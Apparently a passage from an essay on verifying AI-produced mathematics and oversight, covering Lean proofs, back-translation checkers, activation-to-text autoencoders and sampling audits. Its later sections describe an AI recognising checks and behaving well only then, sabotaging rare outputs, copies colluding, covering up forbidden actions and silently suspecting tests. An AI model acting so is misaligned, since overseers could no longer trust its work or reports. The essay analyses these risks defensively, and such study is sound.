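That file covers slightly less than the paper. It allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Maier notes that this matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite number systems can avoid division without changing the exponent. But the Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's more exact claim that the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2.

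Other statements are much harder to read. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the software had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since most garbled versions of a hard theorem would be false and so could not be proved, but it would not rule out a garbled version that happened to be easy to prove.

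The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved in November 2026, involves two further translations. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the conjecture is about polynomials, which here are formulas that take a string of 0s and 1s and give a value between 0 and 1. If a polynomial has degree d and v measures how much its value varies, flipping some single bit must change the value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d. Readers have to check that Lean's definitions of these quantities match the usual ones. The conclusion about quantum computers also depends on an earlier argument by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, who showed that the statement about polynomials rules out exponential speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

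The last translation, into ordinary English, introduced an error that no proof checker could have caught. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof rules out only one kind of speedup, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist.

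Aaronson did not yet understand the proof of his own conjecture, but he believed it because it had passed Lean's check and human experts had read and understood it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman also believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but this authority is unusually easy to test because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check.

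### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean certificate also doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the faulty factorisation gives −1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Back-translation software can hide errors in the same way, by turning a garbled sentence into the expected one.

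Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof uses four extra derivatives to bound a quantity, while the Lean version uses five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who uses the written lemma, which is stronger, in another paper can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

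### How reliable is back-translation of formal statements?

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works like the back-translation of a questionnaire. One model translates the formal statement into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. The team tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. Some statements had planted errors and others had harmless changes of form, so that a checker couldn't succeed just by detecting edits.

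The team compared the tool with a single model that saw the requirement and the formal statement together and got the same advice about what to look for. On Lean statements, the tool's success rate, averaged over right and wrong statements, was 87.9%, and the single model's was 83.2%. The averages leave out a trade-off between the two methods. The last two columns below apply the team's rates to 1,000 statements of which 190 are wrong, matching the 19% error rate that Mohammad and Sheikh found in one system's translations of graduate-level mathematics.

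| Method | Wrong statements caught | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statements missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct comparison | 95.9% | 70.5% | 8 | 239 |
| Blind back-translation | 88.4% | 87.4% | 22 | 102 |

Back-translation raises fewer than half as many false alarms as the direct comparison but misses almost three times as many wrong statements. A mathematician with plenty of time to review flags should therefore prefer the direct comparison. Back-translation had the opposite effect with the physicians, making them more cautious.

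As with leaflets, the check works better when the first model can't see the requirement. When it could, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the wrong statements, presumably because the model described what it expected to find. How much back-translation helps also depends on how good the judge is. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model tested, already averaged 91% to 95% by comparing the texts directly, and adding a back-translation barely helped.

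Other results are less favourable. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the round trip did clearly worse than direct comparison on statements written by models and labelled by people. Mohammad and Sheikh set each method to raise false alarms on 3% of correct statements. Back-translation then caught 58.9% of altered statements, a direct judge caught 63.3%, and their own method caught 89.6%. Their method tests what follows from the formal statement and what the statement follows from, much as question tables test the facts in a leaflet. For example, a correct version of the maximum theorem should imply that any continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 has a highest point, and the swapped version doesn't.

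Round-trip translation can also be checked more strictly with formal languages than with Somali. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates the English back-translation into formal language again, then uses software to test whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. But the paper treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient", because the same misunderstanding can persist through every step.

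*Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) describes how one mathematician combined several checks. The formal version of the main theorem came first and stayed fixed, so the AI couldn't weaken it later to make the proof easier. A model then spent up to 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the translated results of other papers. Finally, AI agents that had never seen the manuscript produced two independent translations of the statements back into English. The mathematician thought it unlikely that an error in translating back would cancel out an error in the original translation, but experience with questionnaires suggests that this sometimes happens, especially when similar systems translate in both directions.

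### Turning a model's internal activity into text

A language model stores its work in progress as long lists of numbers called activations. People can't read them, and no bilingual person can translate them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to make a round trip between activations and text. The first copy turns an activation, h, into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as h′. Training minimizes the difference between h and h′.

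This training rewards a description for carrying information, whether or not it is true as a person would read it. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "Tuesday" meant that the model suspected a trick. The researchers acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable text, but they found the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative over training.

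The team tested whether the descriptions were faithful partly by using facts it already knew, such as whether they revealed a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. It also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately given a hidden fault, and agents with the tool did better than those without. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The team looked for supporting evidence with other methods, including changing the prompt, which resembles playing a call to whales in several contexts. Such checks can rule out some wrong readings, but a method that works on known facts may still fail on a thought that nobody suspected.

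Anthropic needs such tools because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, to improve, test and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

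### Missing experts and motivated errors

The analogy is weakest where no human expert can check the AI's work. Someone deploying an AI translator can usually hire a person who knows the language, even if it takes months, but for some superhuman work there may be nobody to hire. Sandwiching experiments can't settle how well a method works in that situation, because they need experts to do the grading.

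Ordinary translation systems also have no reason to deceive the person checking them. They may learn to produce whatever a scoring program rates highly, but they don't confine their errors to sentences that nobody will read. More capable systems might do so, and Lindsey mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

Deception undermines the arithmetic of sampling. A clean random sample of 300 sentences normally puts the error rate below about 1%. Now suppose that an AI system recognises nine checks out of ten and does flawless work whenever it does. If p is its rate of serious faults the rest of the time, the checks will find faults at a rate of only 0.1 × p. A clean sample of 300 then shows only that:

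0.1 × p ≤ 1%, so p ≤ 10%

If the system recognises every check, a clean sample reveals nothing about its other work. A system might also need to cheat only once. If it sabotages one of 10,000 outputs and a reviewer reads 300 at random, the reviewer has a 3% chance of seeing the bad one.

Comparing two checkers to estimate how many errors both missed assumes that they work independently, but two copies of a model could make the same mistakes or cooperate. *Foundational Challenges* warns that an AI overseer may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it.

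### How the old methods still help

The practical methods can still help. A deployer can choose the sample at random from real work after the system has finished it. There is then no special test for the system to detect, and it can't improve only the items that reviewers will read. This removes the factor of 0.1 from the calculation, but reviewers still have to recognise faults, and clever ones may be hard to spot.

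Experts can often check work that they could not have produced. No human had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but within weeks four researchers had read PSI's proof and written an exposition of it. Experts are limited more by time than by ability. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours for each result in the October release, according to Friedman. The day after that release, Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on one of the problems, compared its proof to something "written by someone who's on psychedelics". A university in this position should, like the county with two Dinka reviewers, save its experts for the results that other people will rely on.

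A proof checker helps most against deception, because it applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A person should write or approve the formal statement before the AI starts work. The overseer should also run the code in isolation and use more than one checker, since Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Most work people want from AI, such as a medical plan or a business strategy, has no formal statement that captures everything they care about. But parts of it may have one, and each part a machine can check leaves the experts less to read.
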